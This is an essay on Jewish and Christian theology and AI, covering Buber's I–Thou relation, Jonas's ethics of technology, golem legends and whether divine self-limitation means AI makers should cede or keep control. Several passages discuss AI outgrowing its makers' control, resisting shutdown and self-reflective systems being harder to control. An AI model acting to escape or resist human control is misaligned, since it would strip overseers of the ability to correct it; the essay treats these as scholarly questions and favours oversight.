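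In *How to Say Thou to a Conscious Machine*, a prize essay in Zygon (2025), a journal of religion and science, Andrew Proudfoot assumes that a machine has become conscious and asks how people should relate to it. The essay relies on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished an "I–It" relation, in which a person studies or uses something, from an "I–Thou" relation, in which a person meets the other as a subject and attends to nothing else. Barth's account of encounter is close enough to Buber's that the theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg accused Barth of projecting it onto God.

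Buber thought that full I–Thou relations are mutual, but he also allowed several unequal ones, and Proudfoot tries each of them on the machine.

- A carved column can put a viewer in touch with its sculptor. This does not fit AI, because what a chatbot writes is not simply what its designers meant.
- A tree cannot answer at all, yet a person who gives it complete attention can meet it as a Thou, without forgetting the botany. Knowing how a machine works would therefore be no obstacle.
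- A cat can return a look, but only for a moment, because it has no language. A conscious machine could keep up a conversation.
- A teacher must see a lesson from the pupil's side as well, while the pupil cannot do the same for the teacher.
- God is beyond comparison with any creature. Proudfoot warns, citing Herzfeld, that to put a machine in God's place would be idolatry.

Proudfoot finds the teacher the most useful model. A newly conscious machine would need somebody to introduce it to a world of other people, as parents do for a child, and its makers would have a duty to help it without exploiting it. Proudfoot also takes from Buber a test of when a machine has moved beyond its own needs. Buber supposed that animals notice things only insofar as they serve the animals' purposes, whereas humans form a "world" of things that exist in their own right. A machine that formed such a world could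 recognise a person as a Thou, but it would still be too alien to substitute for human company.

The comparison with teaching is the weak point, because teachers can imagine the pupil's side partly from having been pupils themselves, while nobody has been a machine. Proudfoot answers that doctors treat illnesses they have never had, but concedes in a note that doctor and patient share the same kind of body. This concession supports Herzfeld's view that having a body is what matters.

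Herzfeld's statements suggest that she would not accept Proudfoot's conclusion. In the Genealogies of Modernity interview, she calls it "wishful thinking" to ask whether AI is our neighbour or should have rights. According to Weiss, *In Our Image* also holds that computers and people have no common ground on which to meet. Human beings can speak to "that of God" in each other, and without this their words and even their help do not reach the other person.

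Herzfeld would probably give Proudfoot the same reply, and Proudfoot half agrees with it. For Buber, people can meet as persons because God, as a person, first enters into relation with them. Proudfoot leaves open whether God would have to do something special to make a conscious machine a person, or whether consciousness would be enough. If God's call makes someone a partner, engineers cannot build a partner by their own efforts, but theologians cannot be certain that God would never call a machine. Herzfeld's own view makes this certainty harder to reach, because, as Weiss notes, by the end of her 2002 book Herzfeld accepts no essential difference between human beings and other creatures. She therefore cannot exclude a machine just because it isn't human, and has to draw the line between living things and everything else.

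Herzfeld and Proudfoot disagree little about present systems. Proudfoot presumes that they are not conscious and says people may use them as they would any other It, which Herzfeld could accept. She had already helped put the harder question on the agenda of a Vatican research group. The group's book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, which she edited with Gaudet and two other colleagues, asks what kinds of relationship people might have with even the most advanced AI.

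### Herzfeld and Delio on relationship

Herzfeld and Delio both reject the idea of the self-sufficient individual and think that people become who they are through others. They disagree about AI, which Delio calls a new node in the web of relationships and Herzfeld treats as a false partner.

Something can be a node in a network of relationships without being a partner in one. A telephone exchange is part of the web that connects a mother with her son, but neither of them has a relationship with the exchange. If Delio means only that AI now carries and alters human relationships, Herzfeld can agree, since that is what worries her. Their dispute begins when Delio calls the chatbot Claude a very good friend. By Barth's criteria, a friend must need help and be able to refuse to give it. A conversation with a chatbot can produce new insights even if the chatbot meets neither condition.

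Delio and Herzfeld also draw different lessons from the Incarnation. Delio, who calls Jesus the exemplary cyborg, finds in it hope for joining human beings to machines. Herzfeld thinks it shows how much the body matters. Her reading is closer to the story, in which God takes on an ordinary human body that can tire, go hungry and be killed.

Herzfeld can better defend people who have few relationships left than Delio can. If personhood grows as relationships deepen and multiply, as Delio holds, the 93-year-old friend might seem to be losing it. On Barth's account, God's relationship with the friend comes first and does not shrink when her visitors stop coming. Delio cannot offer that guarantee as easily, because her God becomes real through what creatures do. But Delio can explain how talking to something that is not a person may change someone for the better, which Barth's marks do not explain.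 People have long had that experience with books and diaries without needing to think of a diary as a friend.

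## Jewish writers on tzimtzum, the golem and technology

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher, wrote about what people owe to a world their inventions could ruin, whereas Herzfeld and Delio mostly discuss what a machine can be to its user. Jonas also came to believe that God had given up all power over the world. Few major thinkers have written both a theology of divine withdrawal and an ethics of modern technology, so his work is a good test of whether one supports the other.

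### A God who kept nothing back

Jonas set out his theology in *The Concept of God after Auschwitz*, a lecture he gave in Tübingen in 1984 when he received a prize. The Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz, and also the prize donor's mother. In *Powerlessness of God?*, the Christian theologian Henrix writes that Jonas felt he owed the dead some answer to their cries to "a mute God". Jonas could no longer accept the traditional answers, that such suffering was punishment for disloyalty to the covenant or that it was martyrdom, because the camp killed small children along with everyone else.

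His own answer is a myth that he admitted inventing. In the beginning, for reasons nobody can know, God entered the world of chance and time and kept back no part that could steer it. Nothing was at risk until life appeared. Life gave God something to affirm but also brought death. Then human beings appeared. They know good from evil and can choose either, and God's fate has depended on what they do ever since. God will receive divinity back at the end "transfigured, or possibly even disfigured". In the meantime God hopes and grieves, and perhaps makes itself felt, but does not intervene.

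Jonas thought that a God who suffers, changes and cares was compatible with Jewish tradition. He knew that a God without omnipotence was not, but he gave two arguments against omnipotence. The first, a logical one, is that power needs something to act on that resists it, so a being with all the power would have nothing to use it on. The second is that God cannot be good, all-powerful and at least partly understandable all at once. After Auschwitz, Jonas held, an all-powerful God could be good only in a sense that no human being could grasp. He considered a wholly hidden God un-Jewish, so he gave up omnipotence.

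Jonas also considered the milder view that God holds back by choice and could stop. He rejected it because such a God should have made an exception, an objection Oord later raised against voluntary kenosis. No rescue came during the Holocaust, and Jonas concluded that God failed to act "because he was not able to".

Jonas's position does not appear in Oord's classification. Jonas's God chose to be powerless, as in voluntary kenosis, but cannot reverse the choice. This answers the complaint that God is like a bystander who could help but does not, but it moves the blame back to the original choice. God left the world to chance, with no means of rescuing it, and took that risk for creatures who had no say in it. Jonas says that God's reasons are unknowable, although he had rejected omnipotence to avoid this kind of hiddenness.

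Jonas appealed to tzimtzum for support, but Henrix shows how much he changed it. In Luria's doctrine, God contracts only partly, leaving a space for the world and remaining sovereign over it. Jonas makes the contraction total, and "withdrawal" hardly describes it, because his God disappears into the world. Jonas asked whether this leaves any room for a relationship with God. He answered that God has nothing more to give and that it is now people's turn to give to God. He connected this with the Jewish legend of thirty-six unknown righteous people whose goodness keeps the world in existence.

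The Jewish theologian Michael Wyschogrod, whom Henrix quotes, took the opposite view. He held that Jewish faith has always included the belief that God can do what people cannot understand, and that this now means believing God will still redeem Israel and the world despite Auschwitz.

### An imperative for technology

Jonas based his ethics on the claim that technology has changed the nature of human action. In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture to scholars of religion, Jonas (1972) pointed out that rules such as "Love thy neighbor as thyself" concern people who are alive at the same time and can affect each other directly. Earlier moralists could leave nature out because nobody could do it lasting harm. In the chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that Jonas discusses, man ploughs the earth year after year and the earth never tires. The effects of modern technology spread across the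 planet, accumulate and cannot be undone. Each effect also changes the conditions for the next decision, so past experience becomes a poor guide.

He therefore proposed a new imperative, that people should act only in ways whose effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasted it with Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles everyone could follow. Kant's rule tests for consistency, and a generation could consistently enjoy itself and let humanity end, so Jonas concluded that the duty to keep humanity going needs another basis. He addressed his imperative more to governments than to individuals, but doubted that elected governments could meet it, because they answer to present interests and "the unborn are powerless".

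By "genuine," Jonas meant more than survival. He argued that each time an impersonal mechanism replaces the human way of handling a human problem, people lose some dignity as responsible subjects, even if they consent and there are no side effects. His examples in 1972 included drugging schoolchildren to make them willing to learn and calming aggressive people with electrodes. The argument applies at least as well to a chatbot that keeps a lonely person content.

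Jonas developed these ideas in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). *Sacrifice and Repentance as Self-Restraint*, an article on Jonas's debt to Judaism, lays out his reasoning. Jonas held that life has purposes, most plainly in human beings, and that by having them it affirms being over non-being. He thought that having purposes is good in itself and infinitely better than having none. Because human beings now have enough power to destroy this good, he argued, they have a duty to limit their freedom. The argument depends on the claim that having purposes is good in itself. Jonas called this an axiom that people grasp by intuition, and he accepted that nothing further supports it. Someone who thinks that a world full of misery is worse than an empty one will not share the intuition.

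The book's best-known rule is to give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss. Jonas gave two main reasons. The first is that people often discover what they value only when it is in danger, so fear can teach them what to protect. He called this the "heuristics of fear" and thought it a useful starting point for ethics, though not the whole of it. The second is that evolution proceeds by tiny steps and can absorb its failures, whereas technology takes "a few colossal" steps and gives up nature's habit of "playing safe", in a passage quoted by TheCollector.

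In 1972 Jonas thought fear was effective against dangers close enough to hit the people who feel it, but useless against distant ones that look innocent at first. By 1979 he was asking people to deliberately imagine the fate of their descendants until they felt afraid for them. That is a lot to ask, and he offered little evidence that people can do it.

Prophets of doom are often wrong, but Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock them when things turn out well. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his reason, which is that such a prophecy "is made to avert its coming". This is fair to forecasters whose warnings people heeded, but too kind to those who were simply mistaken, since nobody could ever show that they were wrong.

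### Whether Jonas's theology supports his ethics

Jonas first told a version of his myth in a 1961 lecture on immortality, where he connected it directly with technology. He spoke of "the shadow of the Bomb" and said that "we literally hold in our faltering hands the future of the divine adventure". He thought people who believed this would be less tempted by fatalism or by indifference to what happens after their deaths.

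Eleven years later, Jonas kept religion and ethics apart. In *Technology and Responsibility* he wondered whether any ethics could control such extreme powers without a sense of the sacred, because only awe of the sacred makes a prohibition absolute, whatever the calculated consequences. But he said that religion "is no longer there to be summoned to the aid of ethics". Since people need an ethics whether or not they have faith, he argued, it has to rest on reason. The publisher of his *The Imperative of Responsibility* describes the book's ethics as "a secular doctrine", and Henrix remarks that it does not seem to have a place for God.

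Other readers connect Jonas's myth to his ethics. The Forward's *One of Most Relevant Thinkers You've Never Heard* presents the burden of making things right as passing from God to humanity. Dias, in *Hans Jonas e a reflexão sobre Deus e ética após Auschwit*, holds that God's abdication makes people responsible for all creation. *Sacrifice and Repentance as Self-Restraint* treats the myth more cautiously, as a powerful but hypothetical addition to an ethics that has to stand without it.

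The cautious reading fits what Jonas wrote. If God cannot intervene, nobody will save people from their own mistakes, but atheists already believe that. The myth adds that God will be damaged as well, which raises the stakes for anyone who believes it. It does not show that people should hold back, because someone who expected no help might decide to build more powerful technology as fast as possible, for protection. Jonas's case for restraint rests on his arguments about scale and irreversible harm, which do not depend on God.

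Jonas's myth also conflicts with his ethics. In the myth, God stakes everything on an outcome that nobody can foresee. Yet according to TheCollector, Jonas holds that people must not risk everything for a better life, and he regards the wish to do so as closer to arrogance than to need. Jonas could reply that God risked God's own being, while people who gamble with humanity's future risk the lives of others. But God's gamble also put others at risk, including the children at Auschwitz. On Jonas's account, then, people have to make up for what God did and would be badly wrong to copy it.

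### Purposes, machines and AI

Long before he wrote about responsibility, Jonas argued against the idea that machines have purposes. He was criticizing cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded and named. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow had proposed that a system behaves purposefully if it uses feedback to steer towards a goal, as a torpedo does when it homes in on a ship.

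Jonas replied in a 1953 essay, later included in *The Phenomenon of Life*, that serving a purpose differs from having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it, and it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits. An animal has to keep taking in food and air to go on existing, so it has needs of its own, and it senses and moves to satisfy them. On Jonas's account, appetite and emotion connect perception with action, and the engineers had left them out. Segall made nearly the same point seventy years later in remarks about machines that have no metabolism and risk nothing.

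The distinction still makes sense for AI systems that pursue a task for hours, because one can ask whether anything matters to the system itself. But it gives little reassurance about safety, since a system can do harm without wanting anything. In 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it.

Jonas died before modern AI existed, but his rule about prophecies would support the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2023 called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky's opponents often reply that nobody has proved the danger. Under Jonas's rule, proof is unnecessary because ignorance of the consequences is itself a reason for restraint when humanity as a whole is at stake.

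Opponents of a halt also predict harm, saying that it would delay new medicines or let a ruthless government build the most powerful systems first. Jonas can answer the objection about medicines, since going without an improvement does not threaten humanity's existence. The objection about a ruthless government is harder for him, because both courses might end in catastrophe, and his rule of giving bad forecasts priority over good ones cannot be used to decide which catastrophe to fear more.

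### Wiener's game and Scholem's computer

Wiener wrote about religion in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on learning machines, machines that copy themselves, and the division of work between people and machines. In Jewish legend, a golem is a humanlike clay creature that a holy man brings to life with divine names or letters.

A draughts program led Norbert Wiener to ask in *God & Golem, Inc.*, "Can God play a significant game with his own creature?" Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the program, which improved with practice until it could beat him. Wiener compared this with the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the devil, whom God also made. If God is all-powerful and all-knowing, the devil is certain to lose and the contest is only a show. Samuel's defeat suggested that a limited maker, at least, can play a significant game with his own creation.

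A contest between maker and creature is real, then, only if the maker does not fully control the creature. Jonas similarly argues that power needs resistance, and Hartshorne claims that God cannot make another being's decision. These theologians want the creature to be independent because love or goodness requires it. Wiener was more worried about that independence. Losing at draughts did Samuel no harm, but Wiener imagined generals who taught a machine war in the same way and found that it pursued victory exactly as they had defined it. He compared such machines with the golem of Prague and with the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally.

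Legend attributes the golem of Prague to Rabbi Judah Loew (died 1609), known as the Maharal. In a familiar version, Loew removed the divine name from the creature's mouth before every Sabbath. One week he forgot, the golem ran wild, and he had to stop it.

Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Kabbalah, retold the legend in 1965 when the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, dedicated a new computer, which he had proposed naming Golem Aleph, or "Golem number one". He explained that the old golem worked by combinations of Hebrew letters and the new one by combinations of two digits. The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* reports that he credited Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann with most of "the magic that has produced the modern Golem". He also warned that a golem is under its creator's control but "may have a dangerous tendency to outgrow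 that control". He ended by asking the golem and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

Scholem's address was partly a joke, and he offered no theory of how a computer might escape. Although few people alive knew Luria's doctrine of tzimtzum better than he did, he chose the golem for his speech about a computer. Most Jewish writers on AI since then have also chosen the golem.

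### Rosen's golem and dybbuk

Michael Rosen, a lawyer and writer in Israel, begins with the American inventor Stephen Thaler, who applied for patents on devices that he said his AI system, DABUS, had invented by itself. The Israeli Patent Office asked the Justice Ministry's experts on Jewish law for an opinion. Their director, Michael Vigoda, compared AI with the fruit, pigeons, honey and fish discussed in Jewish legal sources and concluded that whatever it produces belongs to its human maker. The office refused the patents.

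Rosen's *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks* sorts opinions on AI by whether people see it as an independent agent or as an automaton that returns what people put in, and by whether they welcome it. Rosen finds some truth in all four positions. He uses the legend of the golem to think about AI as an agent, and that of the dybbuk, a spirit that takes over a human body, to think about AI as a reflection of its makers.

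Rosen draws a lesson about motives from the golem. The thirteenth-century Kabbalist Abraham Abulafia praised those who used this knowledge for God's glory and condemned anyone who made a golem to kill an enemy or win fame. Rosen applies this to companies that build AI solely for profit. He also quotes a recipe by Eleazar of Worms, who told the maker to knead unploughed mountain soil with living water and recite particular letters over each limb. Rosen likens this to programming. The comparison fits the computers of Scholem's day better than current AI, because engineers who train a large model have no equivalent of Eleazar's list of letters for each limb.

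Rosen draws his other lesson, about control, from a story in the Talmud. The sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man cannot answer a question, Zeira recognises him as a colleague's creation and tells him to return to dust. Rosen takes the story to mean that people keep both the ability and the moral authority to destroy what they have made. He concludes that people must stay in control of AI at all times, "even if we must shut it down".

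It is easier to accept that people have the authority to shut down an AI than that they will have the ability. One sentence is enough to end the golem, but the story cannot show that engineers will always have such a simple way to stop what they build. Rosen also does not use the fact that Zeira did not make the golem. Zeira is an outsider who ends it after it fails his test, so his role is closer to a regulator's than to that of a developer with an off switch.

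The dybbuk is the more original comparison. Rosen relies on the psychologist Yoram Bilu, who studied records of exorcisms in Jewish communities. According to Bilu, a possessed person could voice forbidden desires, often sexual ones, because everyone attributed them to the spirit. The exorcism cured the person and reminded the onlookers of the rules. Rosen thinks AI similarly brings out the biases and wishes of the society that produces it, so that people can recognise them and do better. The comparison suits language models well, since they are trained on other people's words. But a model's prejudices come from the same writing as its knowledge, so nobody can cleanly remove them the way an exorcist drives out a spirit and leaves the host as before.

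### Drob's requirements for a digital person

Sanford Drob, who also writes on tzimtzum, asks what it would take to make a golem that was fully a person. Some medieval Kabbalists held that only the ten sefirot, the divine attributes through which God creates, could give a golem speech and a soul. In *How to Create a Golem*, Drob takes from them the idea that each sefirah, such as wisdom, kindness or judgement, is both a power of mind and a value.

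Drob replaces the ten sefirot with fourteen "modes of mind", including experience, desire, action, language, relationship, imagination and limitation. He matches each with values and with a way life can have meaning. Relationship, for instance, goes with love and friendship. He admits the list is somewhat arbitrary, but doubts that anyone would agree to live without one of them, except possibly limitation.

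His golem would have to match human performance in every mode, have felt experience, care about values and choose between them, and live a real life, with birth, struggle, loss and the prospect of death. Without felt experience, it would be what philosophers call a zombie, something that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

The last requirement comes from Luria's story of the breaking of the vessels. Drob recalls Rabbi Adin Steinsaltz telling him that values such as compassion can become real only in a broken world on the edge of disaster, because people in Eden would have had nothing to be compassionate about. A programmer could give a machine memories of a parent's death, but Drob says this is not the same as having had a parent and lost one. He compares such a machine to a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa*, which is worth nothing because it lacks the painting's history.

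Drob doubts that digital machines can feel. He argues that human thought depends on cells, which depend on chemistry and the levels below it, whereas a computer's operation does not depend on the details below the level of the chip. He compares an artificial human to a plastic stage forest, which convinces only from a distance. His argument is close to the Whiteheadian one about circuits, though he leaves the question open. He overstates the consensus when he says everyone agrees that present computers manipulate symbols without grasping any meaning, since researchers dispute this.

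More seriously, Drob treats "person" and "human" as equivalent. Every human is born and dies, but a being that did not die might still be a person, as believers suppose angels to be. A newborn lacks several of the fourteen modes but is certainly human. His argument about history also rules out fewer machines than he suggests. It counts against a machine with an invented past, but a robot that had spent twenty years among people, and could be hurt, would have a real past.

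Drob nearly applies tzimtzum to AI. He includes limitation among the fourteen modes because an unlimited mind would see things as God does, and he reads Luria as saying that creation happens through this kind of restriction on what minds can know. He could have argued that anyone who wants to make a person must limit it, but he bases his case on the broken vessels instead. He ends his discussion of machines with the story of Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, whose golem grew so large that Elijah feared it would destroy the world. Elijah was injured removing the divine name from its forehead, and Drob thinks people today may fare worse.

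### Technology as unfinished creation

Navon's entry in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*, begins with the verse in which God rests from the work that God "created to do". The rabbis took the odd phrase to mean that God had left something for people to do, and Navon holds that they do it through technology. Orthodox teaching on technology does not need the golem or the idea of a God who withdraws.

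He cites many rabbinic texts in support. In one midrash, or rabbinic commentary, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are better. Akiva answers that human works are, and produces ears of wheat and white bread to prove it. Other midrashim credit Noah with inventing the plough, which eased the curse of toil laid on Adam, and one attributes his righteousness to his ability to provide food. The Mishnah lists a pair of tongs among the last things God made before the first Sabbath, since a smith needs tongs to forge tongs.

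The same sources also describe the misuse of technology. The Bible does not name the weapon that killed Abel, and the rabbis suggested a stone, a stick or a knife. Navon points out that the Bible condemns the builders of Babel only for wanting to make a name for themselves, not for making bricks. The medieval commentator Nachmanides thought that humanity's dominion over the earth required people to dig and mine, but that anyone who crosses species defies God by adding new kinds of creatures to a finished world.

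Later rabbis disagreed about how wide the limits are. Yisrael Lifshutz, in the nineteenth century, allowed everything that the law gives no reason to forbid. Samson Raphael Hirsch, a few decades younger, held that God lends people their creative power and that they may use it only in God's service. Lifshutz's rule would permit most AI by default, while Hirsch's would require somebody to show what each system is for. Under Nachmanides's commentary, the answer also depends on whether AI is a tool, like mining equipment, or a creature, like a crossbred animal. His commentary favours AI if it is a tool, but gives a reason to stop if it is ever a new kind of being.

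Judah Loew, the rabbi of the golem legend, wrote that God left creation's potential unrealized and that people complete it with their intellect. Navon's account, which draws on this idea, resembles Delio's in treating technology as part of creation. But for Navon, people complete the world without completing God, and they have commandments about when to stop.

One midrash in his collection comes very close to Jonas's view. God shows people the beauty of creation and warns them not to ruin it: "if you corrupt it there is no one to repair it after you." The rabbis who wrote this believed in an all-powerful God. They reached Jonas's conclusion about human responsibility without his theology, by supposing that God had decided not to repair the damage people do.

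### How few writers apply tzimtzum to AI

Very few writers seem to apply tzimtzum itself to AI. Jonas applied a radical version of it to nuclear weapons and, less directly, to technology in general. Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi, treated it as something people can practise in religious life. In a line quoted by the Rabbi Sacks Legacy, he wrote that people make space for God as God makes space for them, by "self-effacement, self-renunciation".

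Other Jewish writing on AI takes different starting points. Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) is a ruling on which principles of Jewish law should govern autonomous machines. Conservative Judaism's law committee approved it by eighteen votes to none. In *A Maimonides for the Age of AI* (2023), Sapir complains that predictions about the future leave out the "transcendental questions", such as what it will mean to be human once machines and genetic engineering have altered people. Jewish News' *Leap of faith* draws on the story of the golem that turned violent.

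Several writers compare AI developers with a God who stays involved. Richard Diamond, in a Times of Israel blog post, likens AI agents to the semi-autonomous creatures of Genesis, who disappoint their maker. In his account, God responds with a flood, covenants, laws and prophets, which is nearly the opposite of withdrawal. Jewish Journal's *Can We Train This Cute Baby Tiger?* compares the position of AI developers with God's after Adam and Eve ate the fruit. The title comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who likened AI to a tiger cub that may kill its owner when it grows up. Hollander's *Rabbi Lamm, Aliens, and Imitating God in the Age of AI* draws on a 1965 essay on extraterrestrial life, in which Norman Lamm considered what need there is for God if humans can reproduce the processes that create life.

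The preference for other images over tzimtzum is understandable, because the golem stories already have a human maker, a creature and a way to stop it, whereas tzimtzum describes something God did before anyone existed to copy it. Luria's school also gave people the work of repair, so a writer looking to Kabbalah for practical guidance is more likely to start with repair than with tzimtzum.

Larry Pfeffer, another Times of Israel blogger, comes closest to asking what tzimtzum would mean for a human maker, though he too doesn't use the word. He starts from a story about Trurl, the robot inventor in Stanisław Lem's fiction, and asks what people can learn from the Creator about being creators. He suggests they might give the beings they make a guidebook like the Torah, or "let them determine their own guiding frameworks".

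## Whether divine self-limitation tells human makers to let go or to hold back

Pfeffer suggests that makers might let their creatures choose their own guiding frameworks. The implied argument is that a good creator limits its control over its creatures so that they can be free, and that people who build AI, as creators, should do the same.

Doncel comes close to this when he asks technicians to imitate God's self-emptying. He adds that they need restraint more than God does, because they are flawed and cause harm. God holds back out of love for the creature, while people should hold back partly because nobody can fully trust them.

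The conclusion that developers should limit their control is also ambiguous. It could mean handing decisions to an AI, leaving the AI unbuilt, or building one that does not control anyone else. A developer cannot do all three, since an AI that is never built cannot make decisions.

### Handing control to the machine

No theologian seems to have argued from kenosis or tzimtzum that people should hand control to AI. Ted Peters (2025), in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, comes nearest to that conclusion, but on other grounds. He worries that if governments confine AI to being a tool, nobody will ever learn whether a machine could become a self. He thinks people might be slavers if they raised such a being and then forced it to serve them.

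Peters takes this from Immanuel Kant's principle that a person is an end and never merely a means. He does not appeal to God's self-limitation, and he leaves the choice between safety and discovery open. His principle would not require makers to hand over control, since parents do not own their six-year-old but still make the family's major decisions.

Other religious writers who welcome autonomous machines want to include them in religious life, not put them in charge. Firebrand's *Sanctifying Silicon & Baptizing Bots* quotes the pastor Christopher Benek, who would encourage an autonomous AI to take part in Christ's redemption of the world.

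*The Tzimtzum Problem*, an essay on the website of a company that takes its name from Kabbalah, applies the doctrine to delegation. It compares a person's intention to the infinite light, because the intention is far richer than anything a machine can carry out and has to contract before the machine can act on it. The essay does not recommend giving up authority, since it is also about what keeps a delegated system honest. The comparison also leaves out the generosity in Luria's story, where God contracts so that something else can exist. A manager who simplifies an instruction just wants the job done.

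### Refusing to build what one could build

The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) gave the fullest theological case for restraint. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, explains that Ellul used "non-power" to mean being able to do something and choosing not to, which he distinguished from both power, the ability itself, and powerlessness, the lack of it. His model was Jesus, whom he regarded as all-powerful, but who refused to perform miracles merely to display his power and did not summon angels to prevent his arrest. Rognon writes that, in practice, non-power means not pursuing every possible innovation when the effects are uncertain, driving more slowly, and declining to compete at work.

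Ellul opposed a rule he named after the physicist Dennis Gabor: "Whatever can be technically realized will be realized." He thought people had come to treat technology as sacred and its advance as fate, and that Christians had a duty to profane it. Greenhalgh draws on this in *Ellul, nuclear weapons, and generative AI* to question the claim that AI is here and everyone must adapt. He admits approving AI courses in his own department for roughly that reason. Jeffrey McPherson, in Northeastern Seminary's *Technology and the Human Person in the Age of AI*, similarly warns against confusing what seems necessary with what is good, and explores Sabbath practices as a response. Song (2024), in *Ellul's Ethics of Non-Power in a Digital World of Technique and Productivity*, applies non-power to the users of technology, who exhaust themselves keeping up with notifications and emails.

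Non-power fits the theology better than transferring control does, because the developer, like Ellul's Jesus, has the power and declines to use it. It is less clear what Ellul thought restraint would achieve. He complained that people who defend non-violence because it works have already accepted efficiency as their standard, and he granted that non-power is not efficient. Yet he also wrote that "only non-power has a chance to save the world", which is a claim about results.

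Ellul's sociology makes the problem worse, because in it technology develops independently of politics and morality, so a refusal to build could not change its course. According to Rognon, Ellul deliberately kept this analysis in permanent tension with his ethics of freedom, as Kierkegaard would have done. Living with that tension may be a good way to be a Christian, but it does not help a legislator judge whether a moratorium could work. The history is more encouraging. Scientists have cloned monkeys, but nobody is known to have cloned a human being, so Gabor's rule has at least one apparent exception.

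Doncel's version of restraint is milder. He urges caution in interfering with ecosystems because people don't know the consequences and because he is concerned for the well-being of later generations. But he also wants people to learn nature's laws well enough to steer evolution and keep the planet habitable, or to move humanity elsewhere if that fails, which is hardly letting go. He asks for restraint for the sake of other people, other cultures and the earth, but not for the sake of an artefact. He adds that a global technological culture should not absorb everyone into the lifestyle of its elite. AI companies could apply this to themselves, since a few of them now supply the same models to most of the world.

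### AI that serves

The advice to build AI that serves people has more support, though some of it comes from slight sources. In the self-published *AI Is Power With A Voice*, Doherty argues that people must order the powers they build toward Christ, whose power "does not become predatory when exalted". He says this does not make safety work optional. The text gives a standard for the machine's conduct, but a developer would still need to work out how to meet it.

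The Slovenian theologian Janez Vodičar (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence God*, connects kenosis with AI more carefully. He relies on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who found three kinds of passivity in human self-awareness. People have bodies they cannot fully control, meet others whose wills differ from theirs, and hear a conscience they did not choose. Vodičar thinks that a machine has no such experience of weakness. For him, kenosis shows that human weakness is a way to God and to other people, so he considers it a false salvation when makers of AI promise an escape from weakness. He concludes that AI should remain "a tool and only a tool".

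Vodičar's own experience makes that conclusion harder to apply. He asked ChatGPT to improve the draft of his abstract, and it added a thesis he had not written, that AI cannot replace the God of Christian revelation. He found the new version better but frightening. Unlike a hammer, AI can change what its user is saying, so keeping it a tool requires somebody to check its changes.

He also suggests that AI may bring about a new kenosis by surpassing people and reminding them that they are fragile. That stretches the word too far, because in Philippians Christ empties himself voluntarily, and a translator who loses her work to a machine has not chosen to give up anything.

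Kenotic ethics has generally dealt with power over people. In a chapter on the theologian Lucien Richard, Kronberg's *Kenosis as a Spirituality and an Ethic* (2018) treats power as self-limitation and as solidarity through service. Her thesis concerns the church in a secular society, not technology. She warns that people will not listen to an authoritarian church that does not listen to them. An AI company with great influence over its users is in a somewhat similar position. Applied there, her approach would mean limiting the company's power over its users, which is different from limiting its power over its software.

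The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* asks for restraint towards the machine, although its author thinks robots lack minds. The concern is the owner's character, as it would be with a girl who smashes her doll because she can. Such restraint doesn't reduce the owner's authority over the machine, just as a farmer who treats animals kindly still controls where they go.

*What kind of AI god should we create*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a superintelligent AI in God's role, with human beings as the creatures who need room. The writer hopes that the AI would limit itself, respecting human agency enough to leave people their struggles and mistakes.

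The debate over whether God will not or cannot control others then becomes a question about how to design AI. An AI that could take control but chooses not to might change its mind, as Inbody worried a self-limited God might, so people living under it would depend on its continuing goodwill. Oord's God, who cannot control anyone, is a safer model for AI than Polkinghorne's, who chooses not to. But engineers do not yet know how to give a powerful AI a nature it could never act against.

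### What the gift of freedom requires

The argument for letting go assumes that the AI can receive the freedom God gave to creatures, the freedom to act and, above all, to love. Peters holds that this kind of agency needs a self that forms its own goals, and he does not think present systems have one. His description of language models as sentence completers is too simple, because developers also train them to carry out tasks. But even a system that pursues a task for days may have no self that would benefit from freedom. If so, handing it control would in practice give more power to whoever owns or instructs it.

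Giving an AI freedom would make more sense if the AI became a self, but it would also be more dangerous. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that a system able to reflect on its own values may be substantially harder to align and control. Evidence that an AI deserved freedom would therefore also be a reason to be careful about granting it.

The maker also has to be good and wise. Peters cites the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, who sees the danger in human sin and compares AI to a golem or genie that does what people ask. Green's point is a reason not to let go, because flawed makers may have built a flawed AI without noticing, but it is equally a reason not to let developers keep all the control for themselves. The sensible response to untrustworthy makers is to have other people check them, and an AI that answers to nobody would not provide that check.

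God's example helps developers least on the question of who gets hurt. In Premier Christianity in 2023, George Pitcher wrote that God may be able to let humanity destroy itself through free will and then start again from nothing. For that reason he doubted that trust in God is enough to guide people on AI, and he mentioned the unimaginable suffering along the way. Developers cannot start again, and they cannot make amends to the dead, which Moltmann expects God to do at the end of history.

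In Philippians, Christ also gives up his own standing. A company that lets its software make decisions about strangers mostly gives up the strangers' security, without their consent, and may well keep the profits. If kenosis means accepting a loss for someone else's good, a kenotic company would at least have to accept liability for the harm its systems do.

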